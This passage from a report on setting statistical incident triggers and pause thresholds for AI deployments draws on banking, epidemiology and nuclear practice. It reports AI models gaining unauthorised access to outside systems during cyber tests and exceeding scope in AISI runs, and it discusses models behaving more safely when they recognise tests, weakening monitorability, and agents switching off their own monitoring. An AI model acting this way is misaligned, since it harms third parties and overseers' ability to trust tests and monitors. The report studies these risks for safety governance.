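| 99.9% | 9 incidents | One every 81 years | 47 weeks | 6.5 weeks |

The same formula gives the average wait before a trigger fires. At six incidents a week, 39 percent of weeks have the seven or more needed to fire the 99 percent trigger, so the average wait is 1/0.39, or 2.5 weeks. About 15 incidents occur before that trigger fires, compared with about 39 for the 99.9 percent trigger. A developer that replaces its models every few months gains little from limiting false alarms to one in 81 years, and the higher trigger leaves the problem undetected for four more weeks on average.

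Counting over a longer period can reduce both errors. In a block of four weeks, the developer expects eight incidents, and a 99 percent trigger fires at 16. False alarms then come about once every nine years. If the rate doubles at the start of a block, the average wait for the trigger falls from 9 to 7.5 weeks. If it triples, the wait rises from 2.5 to about 4 weeks, because the developer checks the count only at the end of the block. The developer could use a weekly trigger to catch sudden jumps and a four-week trigger to catch slower drift, but this would cause somewhat more false alarms.

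The UK Health Security Agency runs a baseline trigger on weekly disease counts. As *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* explains, the agency fits a model to the previous five years, allowing for trend and season, and flags any week that reaches the 99.5 percent quantile of the expected count. The model gives less weight to unusually high past weeks, so that an old outbreak does not raise the baseline and hide a new one.

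Disease surveillance also provides evidence of how a stricter limit on false alarms affects detection. In *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, the false alarm rate affected performance more than the size of the outbreak did. With false alarms at about 5 percent, one method found 62 of 64 smaller outbreaks. At about 1 percent, it found only 39, and the median delay for those it did find quadrupled. A version of the hidden Markov model, which assumes that a disease switches between unseen states, still found 60 of the 64 at the lower rate. A developer may therefore gain more from a better detector than from a different false alarm rate.

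One weakness of the Poisson calculation is that AI incidents probably cluster, since a single flaw or a single user can cause several. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. Suppose the average stays at two a week but clustering makes the variance three times what the Poisson formula implies. Under a negative binomial distribution, which the UK agency uses to allow for extra variation, the trigger at seven would then fire falsely every 17 weeks instead of every four years. The 99 percent trigger would have to move to 12 incidents and the 99.9 percent trigger to 18.

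The other weakness is that the trigger uses a raw count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts mix the frequency of harm with the amount of use and people's readiness to report. If use doubles and each session is as safe as before, the developer will see an average of four incidents a week, and the trigger at seven will fire about every nine weeks. Counting incidents per session corrects for changes in use but not for changes in reporting.

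Using even a well-measured baseline means treating the current level of harm as acceptable. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, recommend baseline triggers for harms that are always present at a low level in a large population. They cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that fired whenever such harm existed would fire constantly, so they propose watching for abnormal changes in its rate, severity or distribution. They also caution that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to set reliable baselines. And a baseline trigger would not fire if the figure held steady at 500,000, even if that was unacceptable, so a risk tolerance is needed to judge the level itself.

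### Requiring proof that the risk is low enough

Suppose the developer will also tolerate a severe event, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring, in at most 1 in 10,000 sessions. If no such event occurs in n sessions, the upper bound on its probability is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9 percent, as for a bank with no breaches. To show that the probability is within the limit, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 sessions without the event at 95 percent confidence, or 69,000 at 99.9 percent.

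| Confidence level | Clean sessions needed | Sessions needed if one event occurs | Chance that a system with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 fails to stay clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 26% |
| 99% | 46,000 | 66,000 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 69,000 | 92,000 | 50% |

Here a higher confidence level means more caution and more false alarms. A system with one-tenth of the tolerated risk has an even chance of failing the 99.9 percent test on its first attempt. But a system with exactly the tolerated risk passes that test only once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in 20 for the 95 percent test.

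Suppose the developer has recorded eight minor incidents this week and has had 50,000 sessions without a severe one. At 99 percent confidence, the baseline trigger fires and the upper-bound trigger does not, because the bound is 0.92 in 10,000. At 99.9 percent, the baseline trigger does not fire, because it requires nine incidents, but the upper-bound trigger does, because the bound rises to 1.4 in 10,000. With the same evidence, raising the confidence level makes the baseline trigger harder to set off and the upper-bound trigger easier to set off.

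A baseline trigger puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop, because they must show that something has changed. An upper-bound trigger instead requires those who want to continue to show that the risk is tolerable, and it fires when evidence is too scarce to do so. A new system has no clean sessions, so an upper-bound trigger fires on the first day. It therefore works best as a condition for expanding a deployment, with the early sessions coming from tests or a small, closely watched release.

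The session counts assume that sessions are independent, that each carries the same risk, and that future sessions will resemble past ones. If sessions come in batches of ten near-identical tasks that all go well or go wrong together, 30,000 sessions amount to only 3,000 independent trials. The 95 percent bound is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the tolerance. A new model version, or users who discover a new way to misuse the old one, can make the whole record irrelevant.

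A clean record also depends on someone noticing the events. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If a developer's monitors missed the same share and nobody else reported the missed incidents, the developer would need about 49,000 clean sessions instead of 30,000. For types of harm with no recorded cases, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends reading the empty record as "absence of evidence".

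The tolerance needs its own justification, and other industries offer some precedents. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the aviation limit is met, from the operating record alone, would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure. A tolerance that strict has to rest on an understanding of how the system can fail, which AI developers mostly lack.

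### Deriving the level from costs

Weather forecasters have a standard method for deciding when to act on an uncertain danger. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) gives a version in which protection costs C whether or not the danger arrives. Going without protection costs L if the danger arrives, so if the danger has probability p, the average cost is p × L. Protection is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. A farmer who can save a €1,000 crop by spending €100 should act when the chance of frost exceeds 10 percent.

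The same rule can be written as a confidence level. The farmer acts unless at least 90 percent sure there will be no frost, and in general the right level is 1 − C/L. A level of 99.9 percent therefore implies that protection costs one-thousandth of the loss. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) expresses this as the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, which at 99.9 percent is 999 to 1. Estrella's formula for bank capital gives the same ratio. Because any choice of level implies a ratio of costs, the people choosing it can check whether they believe that ratio.

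A pause may come too late to prevent all of the harm. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) covers this case with the threshold C/(L + C − M), where M is the total loss if the event happens despite the action, including the cost of acting. If a pause averts a share a of the harm H, then M is C + (1 − a) × H, and the threshold becomes C/(a × H). The developer should pause when

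p × H × a > C

Suppose a two-week pause costs €2 million and would avert 80 percent of any harm that would otherwise begin in those two weeks. For a harm of €10 million, perhaps from leaked customer data, the pause would avert €8 million and is worthwhile if the probability of the harm exceeds 25 percent. For a harm of €20 billion, perhaps from a long failure of a national payment system, the pause would avert €16 billion, and the break-even probability is 0.0125 percent, or 1 in 8,000.

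These correspond to confidence levels of 75 percent and 99.9875 percent. The banking level of 99.9 percent would be right for a harm of €2.5 billion, but too strict for the data leak and too lax for the payment system. A developer that uses one level for every kind of incident will be too strict or too lax about most of them.

The rule is least reliable for the largest harms. To show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the payment failure has a probability below 1 in 8,000 per fortnight, the developer would need 24,000 fortnights without one, or more than 900 years. The developer could use expert estimates instead, but these might range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The pause costs €2 million, and it averts an average of €16 million of harm if the first estimate is right but only €160,000 if the second is. Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI risk should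 inform decisions but not yet determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on tests of what a model can do.

The costs are uncertain too. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) notes that the costs of a policy, and of the outcome it is meant to prevent, are often impossible to observe and can differ between the policymaker and the public. It recommends repeating the calculation for many cost ratios and reporting where the decision changes. A developer's safety team could tell its board that the pause is worthwhile if the probability of the payment failure exceeds 1 in 8,000. The board could debate that claim more easily than an unexplained confidence level of 99.9 percent.

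Irreversible harm is a problem for the cost rule, which minimises average losses over many decisions. A developer that causes a large enough catastrophe will not be able to offset it with later successes, but it can end a mistaken pause as soon as it learns more. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety the larger and less reversible the harm is. The Dutch nuclear industry applies such a margin to accidents that kill many people. Its limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for accidents with a hundred. Ten times as many deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold, whereas the cost rule would lower it only tenfold.

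### A ladder of actions

A developer has many options short of a full pause. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing features, prohibiting risky uses and shutting the model down. They warn that a shutdown can break products other companies have built on the model, and in some industries could lead to deaths. In one of their scenarios, a company responds to misuse by limiting prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

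Cheaper actions are worth taking at lower probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the cost rule to answers from AI systems that may contain a fault. If the probability of a fault is 30 percent, an answer is worth reviewing when the review costs 20 percent of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40 percent. An incident policy can set a separate threshold for each action in the same way.

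To do this, the developer has to turn its weekly count into a probability that something is wrong, which the confidence level does not give. Suppose that before looking at the count, the developer puts the chance that the incident rate has tripled from two to six a week at 1 percent, and otherwise assumes nothing has changed. A count of k incidents is 3^k × e^(−4) times as likely at the tripled rate as at the normal one. For seven incidents that ratio is 40, which raises the probability of a tripled rate from 1 to 29 percent. For nine incidents, when the 99.9 percent trigger fires, the ratio is 360, which raises the probability to 78 percent and leaves about a one-in-five chance that nothing has changed.

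Suppose a tripled rate would cause €20 million of harm if nobody acted. Each action in the table is added to the ones above it.

| Action | Extra cost | Extra harm averted if the rate has tripled | Break-even probability | Fires at | Share of normal weeks in which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | €20,000 | €2 million | 1% | 4 incidents | 1 in 7 |
| Escalate to senior managers | €80,000 | €2 million | 4% | 5 incidents | 1 in 19 |
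| Restrict the riskiest features | €1 million | €8 million | 12.5% | 7 incidents | 1 in 221 |
| Pause | €3.6 million | €6 million | 60% | 9 incidents | 1 in 4,200 |

With these costs, the 99 percent trigger is right for restricting features and the 99.9 percent trigger for pausing, but a 99.9 percent trigger for investigating would be far too late. The right trigger also depends on the next-cheapest action. If the developer had never prepared a way to restrict features, a pause would be the next step after escalation. It would then cost €4.6 million and avert €14 million, which gives a break-even of 33 percent, so the developer should pause at eight incidents instead of nine.

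If the harm were €200 million and the actions still averted the same shares of it, the developer should investigate at two incidents, escalate at three, restrict at four and pause at six. Two is the normal weekly count, so investigation would become routine. The pause would come at roughly the 95 percent trigger instead of the 99.9 percent one. A baseline trigger should therefore use a lower confidence level when the potential harm is larger.

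The developer should take cheap, reversible steps early for another reason, which the table doesn't show. A €20,000 investigation may show within a day whether the rate has really changed, and so prevent both a needless pause and a late one. The developer can also lift a mistaken restriction the next morning, whereas waiting could allow a data theft that it can't undo. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic restrictions where a failure could spread quickly, and human decisions where the case needs careful thought or the monitors have missed something.

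OpenAI's 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof between the first and second stages of escalation. The automated investigator first needs evidence of a likely violation, much as a baseline trigger needs evidence of a change. Staff must then disprove the alert or pause. The company can tolerate many alerts at the first stage because each causes little disruption, and it can pause at the second without proof of danger.

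Early steps do add alerts, and people who see too many stop paying attention. Sidhu and colleagues recommend balancing false alarms against misses and reviewing the balance periodically. Taggart and colleagues, who work for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, found that yearly targets for the two errors can discourage warnings. The bureau aims to warn of at least 70 percent of dangerous fire weather, with no more than 40 percent of its warnings false. If forecasters had good detection but too many false alarms late in the year, they could best meet both targets by warning only when danger was almost certain. A safety team with a yearly limit on false alarms would have the same reason to withhold less certain alerts late in the year.

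Taggart and colleagues also advise against changing the relative weight of misses and false alarms from one level of a public warning to the next. Where different weights are essential, they suggest separate warning products. A ladder like this one seems to go against the general advice, but it fits the suggestion of separate products reasonably well because each step tells different people to do different things. The engineer who investigates at four incidents and the customers who lose access at nine do not need to follow the same scale. The general advice applies more directly to any alert level that the developer publishes.

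### Events that need no count

Some events are so serious, and so rare in normal operation, that one is enough to trigger a response. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Gomez and colleagues propose similar **unconditional triggers** for AI. Their list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of the developer's control over a model. Any of these would lead to international escalation, even if no harm had yet occurred.

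They justify acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. For example, a developer may notice that its model has explained how to make a nerve agent, but it cannot see what the user does next. If the developer waited for confirmed harm, it would have to rely on someone else to discover that harm.

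A baseline trigger would also fire at the first such event. If one normally occurs less than once in 1,000 weeks, the 99.9 percent quantile of the weekly count is zero, so a single event exceeds it. With a written list, though, nobody has to estimate the normal rate or argue about it during an emergency. The list has to stay short, because a common event on it would set off constant alarms.

Staff still have to establish what happened. Gomez and colleagues tried their full set of criteria on ten incidents. A cyber-espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool qualified for immediate escalation. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. An unconditional trigger for suspected events would have caught the plot, along with many false reports. A developer can handle this by requiring immediate escalation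 on suspicion and a pause if staff cannot rule the event out within a fixed time.

### Where the comparison with capital breaks down

Capital absorbs a loss after it happens, while a pause can only prevent one. The example bank's €586 million protects it even if nobody saw the recession coming, but a pause doesn't help if the trigger fires too late. Suppose the incident rate triples and the harm becomes irreversible after four weeks. The 99 percent trigger fires in time in 86 percent of cases, and the 99.9 percent trigger in only 48 percent. An AI developer that uses a confidence level to set a trigger therefore also needs to know how quickly the trigger will fire.

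Excess caution is also harder for an AI developer to reverse than for a bank. A bank that holds more capital than it needs can return it to shareholders later, but a developer that pauses without cause cannot recover the lost time and may lose customers to a competitor. This is a reason to spend money on better detection and on restrictions prepared in advance before setting a very cautious trigger for a full pause.

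Mehta, who proposes safety buffers for AI modelled on bank capital, lists further limits of the comparison. A bank's accounts have to balance, so an auditor can check its capital, but no accounting rule ties an AI system's capabilities to anything an auditor can add up. This makes the evidence for a trigger easier to manipulate. For example, a developer that needed 69,000 clean sessions could run 69,000 trivial ones. Mehta warns that developers have direct incentives to improve their scores without reducing the risk, as banks did with their models. An outside auditor would need access to the sessions and a say in which ones count.

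A bank's trading partners, in the swap market for example, also keep reassessing whether it might fail. Mehta finds no equivalent for AI developers. Outsiders could hardly play that role now because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, developers hold almost all the early evidence of most kinds of incident and have the least incentive to report it. Supervisors also have less time to use their judgment, because AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, while a credit cycle lasts several years.

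The most serious difference on Mehta's list is that AI has no lender of last resort. When bank capital proves too small, a central bank can lend to the whole system and limit the damage, but nobody has a comparable way to contain a misaligned AI system once it has spread. An AI trigger set at banking's 99.9 percent standard would therefore have weaker support from other safeguards. This is a reason for more caution than in banking where the harm could spread, with a higher level for an upper-bound trigger and a lower one for a baseline trigger.

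Much of the harm from AI would also fall on people outside the company. Suppose the developer in the €10 million example would bear only a tenth of the harm, through compensation and lost customers. Even if the harm were certain, a pause would save it only €800,000 and cost €2 million, so it would never pause on financial grounds. Bank failures hurt outsiders too, but a capital requirement at least makes shareholders lose their own money first. A pause rule does nothing similar unless the law makes the developer liable. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

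Mehta anticipates the objection that the proposal is falsely rigorous. A critic could say that the measures are estimates built on other estimates, and that AI moves too fast for the kind of supervision Basel relies on. Ratios and buffers would then look exact and give false assurance, because the conditions that make them work in banking would be missing. Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of the Basel rules but not their form, and that pilot exercises would calibrate the measures and could prove them wrong.

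The reply is fair for an experiment but weaker for a rule already in force. Mehta's exercises would simulate events such as an attempted theft by an insider, and measure how quickly people sort reports and adopt fixes. They could show whether a pause would come in time, but not how often real thefts occur, so they could not confirm that a threshold sits at the 99.9th percentile rather than the 99th. Banking differs less from AI here than the critic supposes, since regulators adjusted their own 99.9 percent to reach a familiar total for capital and cannot test it against yearly losses either.

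A developer can avoid some of the false precision by publishing the rule in terms that others can check. Others can check "Pause at nine incidents a week" if the developer also states what counts as an incident, the rate it considers normal and its assumptions about clustering. With the clustering in the earlier example, a week with nine incidents would occur about once every nine months even at the normal rate, which the label "99.9 percent" would hide.

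## What can be measured about rare AI harms

A baseline trigger needs a record of how often incidents normally happen, and an upper-bound trigger needs evidence about how likely a severe incident is. Developers have thousands of recorded cases of some harms and none of others, and they have the least data to support a 99.9 percent standard for the harms that most need one.

### Frequent behaviours in logged use

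The best data cover behaviours that occur daily in ordinary use. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in which fewer than 1 in 1,000 showed severe potential to disempower the user. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the sample would contain 1,500 cases, and the standard error from chance alone would be 2.6 percent of the estimate.

Mislabelled conversations can cause much larger errors. Nobody can read 1.5 million conversations, so a developer has to rely on an automated classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it adds about 1,500 false cases and doubles the measured rate. The developer can correct for this, because there are plenty of cases to check. If staff read 400 flagged conversations and find that half are harmless, the share of harmless conversations among all those flagged is probably between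 45% and 55%.

Baselines from different companies are not yet comparable. Anthropic's category overlaps with, but is not the same as, the mental health risk factors that OpenAI counts. The rate in the Claude conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, so a baseline from a year earlier may no longer apply.

A baseline trigger on daily counts has only one data point per day, however many conversations that day contains. Two years of records give 730 daily counts. About seven of them are expected to exceed the 99 percent quantile, so the developer can estimate that threshold roughly from the record. Fewer than one is expected to exceed the 99.9 percent quantile, so that threshold has to come from an assumed distribution, such as the Poisson.

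### Rare behaviours in logged use

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests, training and internal work. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

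Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of 1 in 120 million. The upper bound is 1 in 53 million at 95 percent confidence and 1 in 33 million at 99.9 percent, so using the higher confidence level raises the bound by less than a factor of two. The choice of transcripts matters far more, since three incidents in the original 141,000 is a rate of 1 in 47,000, about 2,500 times as high. The 481 million include hundreds of millions of transcripts without any flagged sign of internet access, in which the model probably had no chance to break into anything.

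The four incidents also had a common cause. One evaluation partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration connected the model, which had been told it was in a simulation, to the open internet. They are therefore closer to one observation than to four for the purpose of estimating how often such failures occur.

A single setup can have a high failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. A developer whose model has a low average failure rate therefore still knows little about what will happen when a customer builds a new kind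 of setup.

### Forecasting from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for developers to estimate how likely a rare failure is before it happens, using a test in which the model never visibly fails.

A normal test records whether each answer was harmful. But a model's answers vary at random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues measured each query's **elicitation probability**, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. They then used extreme value theory to forecast how high this probability would be for the most effective query in a much larger set. They converted each probability p into a score:

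score = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries. In the invented example below, the developer has tested 1,000 queries, so the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Typical highest elicitation probability | −ln p | Score |
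|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 4.1 | −1.41 |

The score rises by about 0.41 for each tenfold increase in queries. The developer would almost certainly have seen 1,000 harmless answers, but should expect one of 100,000 similar queries to produce a harmful answer about once in every 60 tries.

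To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

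Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

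Jones and colleagues also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. They forecast how often the instructions would lead it to choose the misaligned answer. Their average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the bell-curve forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in practice.

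The slope of a line through ten points has a standard error of roughly a third, which alone widens the example's forecast of 1 in 60 to a range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 24. The experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold, whereas widely used models answer billions of queries a day. Extending the example's line to a billion queries gives a probability of 45 percent, but nobody has tested whether the line stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues also assumed that real queries resemble the test queries, and left changes in how people use a model for later work.

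### Measuring rarer outputs

Other researchers have tried to measure very small probabilities directly. Plain sampling is slow. An output with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in a billion answers, and estimating that probability with a standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 billion. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead altered a model's weights so that it produced the rare output often, then scaled down each occurrence to correct for the change. If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, each such answer counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate can be badly wrong if the original model would give some version of the output that the altered model rarely produces.

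Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. In the tests that were easiest to verify, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, on average, for probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

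That precision can be enough for an upper-bound trigger. Suppose the risk tolerance is 1 in 10 million answers and the estimate is 1 in 100 million. The true rate could be as high as 1 in 6 million, which exceeds the tolerance, so the trigger fires. An estimate below 1 in 160 million would not set it off. But Yang and colleagues used fixed prompts and models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, very small by current standards.

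Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shifted their sampling towards partly written answers that seemed likely to end in the rare event. This did not require building a second model, and it worked better than plain sampling on modern large models too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that one existing method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because it treats features of a model's internal activity as independent when they are not. An upper-bound trigger based on that method would err on the side of caution and fire too often.

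All of these methods estimate the probability that a model produces a certain output. A developer still has to work out how likely that output is to cause harm, which depends on what people do with it.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who finds a query that works one time in 60 will repeat it and may share it. About 270 attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. The average success rate over random queries is then a poor measure of the danger, and last month's logs mostly contain tactics that defenders have already seen.

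Researchers therefore turn to expert judgment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime built by the research organisation SaferAI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. In an invented example, 100 groups that each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success would cause $100 million of damage a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the total would be about $506 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each of the four estimates is too low by a factor of two, the total is too low by a factor of 16.

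For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their reasons and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate five kinds of expert.

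The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities of success, but the simulated ones expected smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates also had heavier tails for more capable AI, and a few very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the range. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern, so a developer who used them to save time could lose much of the information about the tail.

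Even the human estimates are unlike a bank's value-at-risk, because they show how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss rather than how much losses vary from year to year. The extreme quantiles also depend on very few people. Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight, so if one expert is far more pessimistic than the rest, the 99.9 percent quantile of the combined estimate is that person's 99.1 percent quantile. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can find out where they disagree.

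Other surveys collect estimates of large events directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked experts about AI that could help people create self-spreading malicious software. The median estimate of the probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when experts assumed this capability was widely available. Expected yearly damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

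*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Observation cannot show which figure is right soon enough to be useful, because ruling out a yearly risk of 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 200 years without such an epidemic.

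### Catastrophes nobody has seen

The largest harms are hard even to define. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Spread evenly over four and a half years, that is 2.8 percent a year, or 28 times the yearly failure rate that the Basel formula allows a bank. But the survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. These are very different events, so a developer can learn little from their combined probability about which to guard against.

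Analysts may also fail to consider the harm that eventually occurs. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls this the main limit of current risk analysis, because nobody can assign a probability to a harm that nobody has thought of. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate their probability and cost. Separating the two tasks could reduce experts' tendency to overestimate risks that have recently had a lot of attention, a bias described in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). But the list of scenarios would still be incomplete. If it covers only half of the real risk, even perfect estimates for every scenario will add up to half the correct total.

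Nuclear engineers face a smaller version of this problem because they can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail. They estimate the probability of each part failure or human error, then combine these into the probability of an accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method does not transfer easily to general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, the paper found no consensus on the best available method for modelling AI risk.

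### Shared flaws, new versions and recognised tests

Sessions do not have to succeed or fail in identical batches for a large sample to lose most of its information. Suppose a developer has a million sessions without a severe event, from 100 customer setups with 10,000 sessions each. If the sessions were independent, the 95 percent upper bound would be about 1 in 330,000. Sessions in the same setup share instructions and tools, so suppose their outcomes have a correlation of 0.01. A standard formula for clustered samples then gives

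effective sessions = 1,000,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 9,900

and the bound rises to 1 in 3,300. As in the Basel formula, the correlation matters enormously and is hard to estimate.

The developer also runs many copies of the same model. If a hidden flaw appears only under some rare condition, such as a particular kind of request, every copy has it, and a million sessions without that condition provide no evidence about it. For such a flaw, each model version is closer to a single observation. A developer that has released 30 versions without a catastrophe can say with 95 percent confidence only that the probability of a catastrophe is below about 10 percent per version. This estimate also assumes that the next version resembles the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of the dangers from its own models, lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies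 might change suddenly with scale.

Tests become less informative when a model recognises them. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

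The size of the error depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 tests without a severe event, but in 43 percent of them the model recognised the test and behaved more safely than it otherwise would. Only 17,100 tests then count, and the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of severe events rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,700, which is manageable. But if the model recognises exactly the tests that would reveal severe misconduct, none of the 30,000 count, and running more will not help.

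Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems, but it may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report from AISI, found that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. For instance, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning that monitors would read.

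A growing risk can look stable if monitoring gets worse. If the true number of incidents doubles while the share that monitors catch falls from 80 to 40 percent, the recorded count stays the same and a baseline trigger does not fire. A developer can check for this by planting known incidents and measuring how many its monitors catch.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Because of these difficulties, Koessler and colleagues advised companies in 2024 not to base decisions directly on risk estimates. In principle, they prefer a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. Such a threshold is defined in terms of what society cares about, and it makes it harder for a company to decide after the fact that a risk is acceptable. But a company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce low estimates.

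They therefore suggest that a company first set a risk threshold and use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the risk above it. Those capabilities would become its capability thresholds, and the company would rely mainly on them to decide whether a model needs more safeguards. The uncertain risk estimate would still affect these decisions, but the company would make the estimate before any particular release depended on it.

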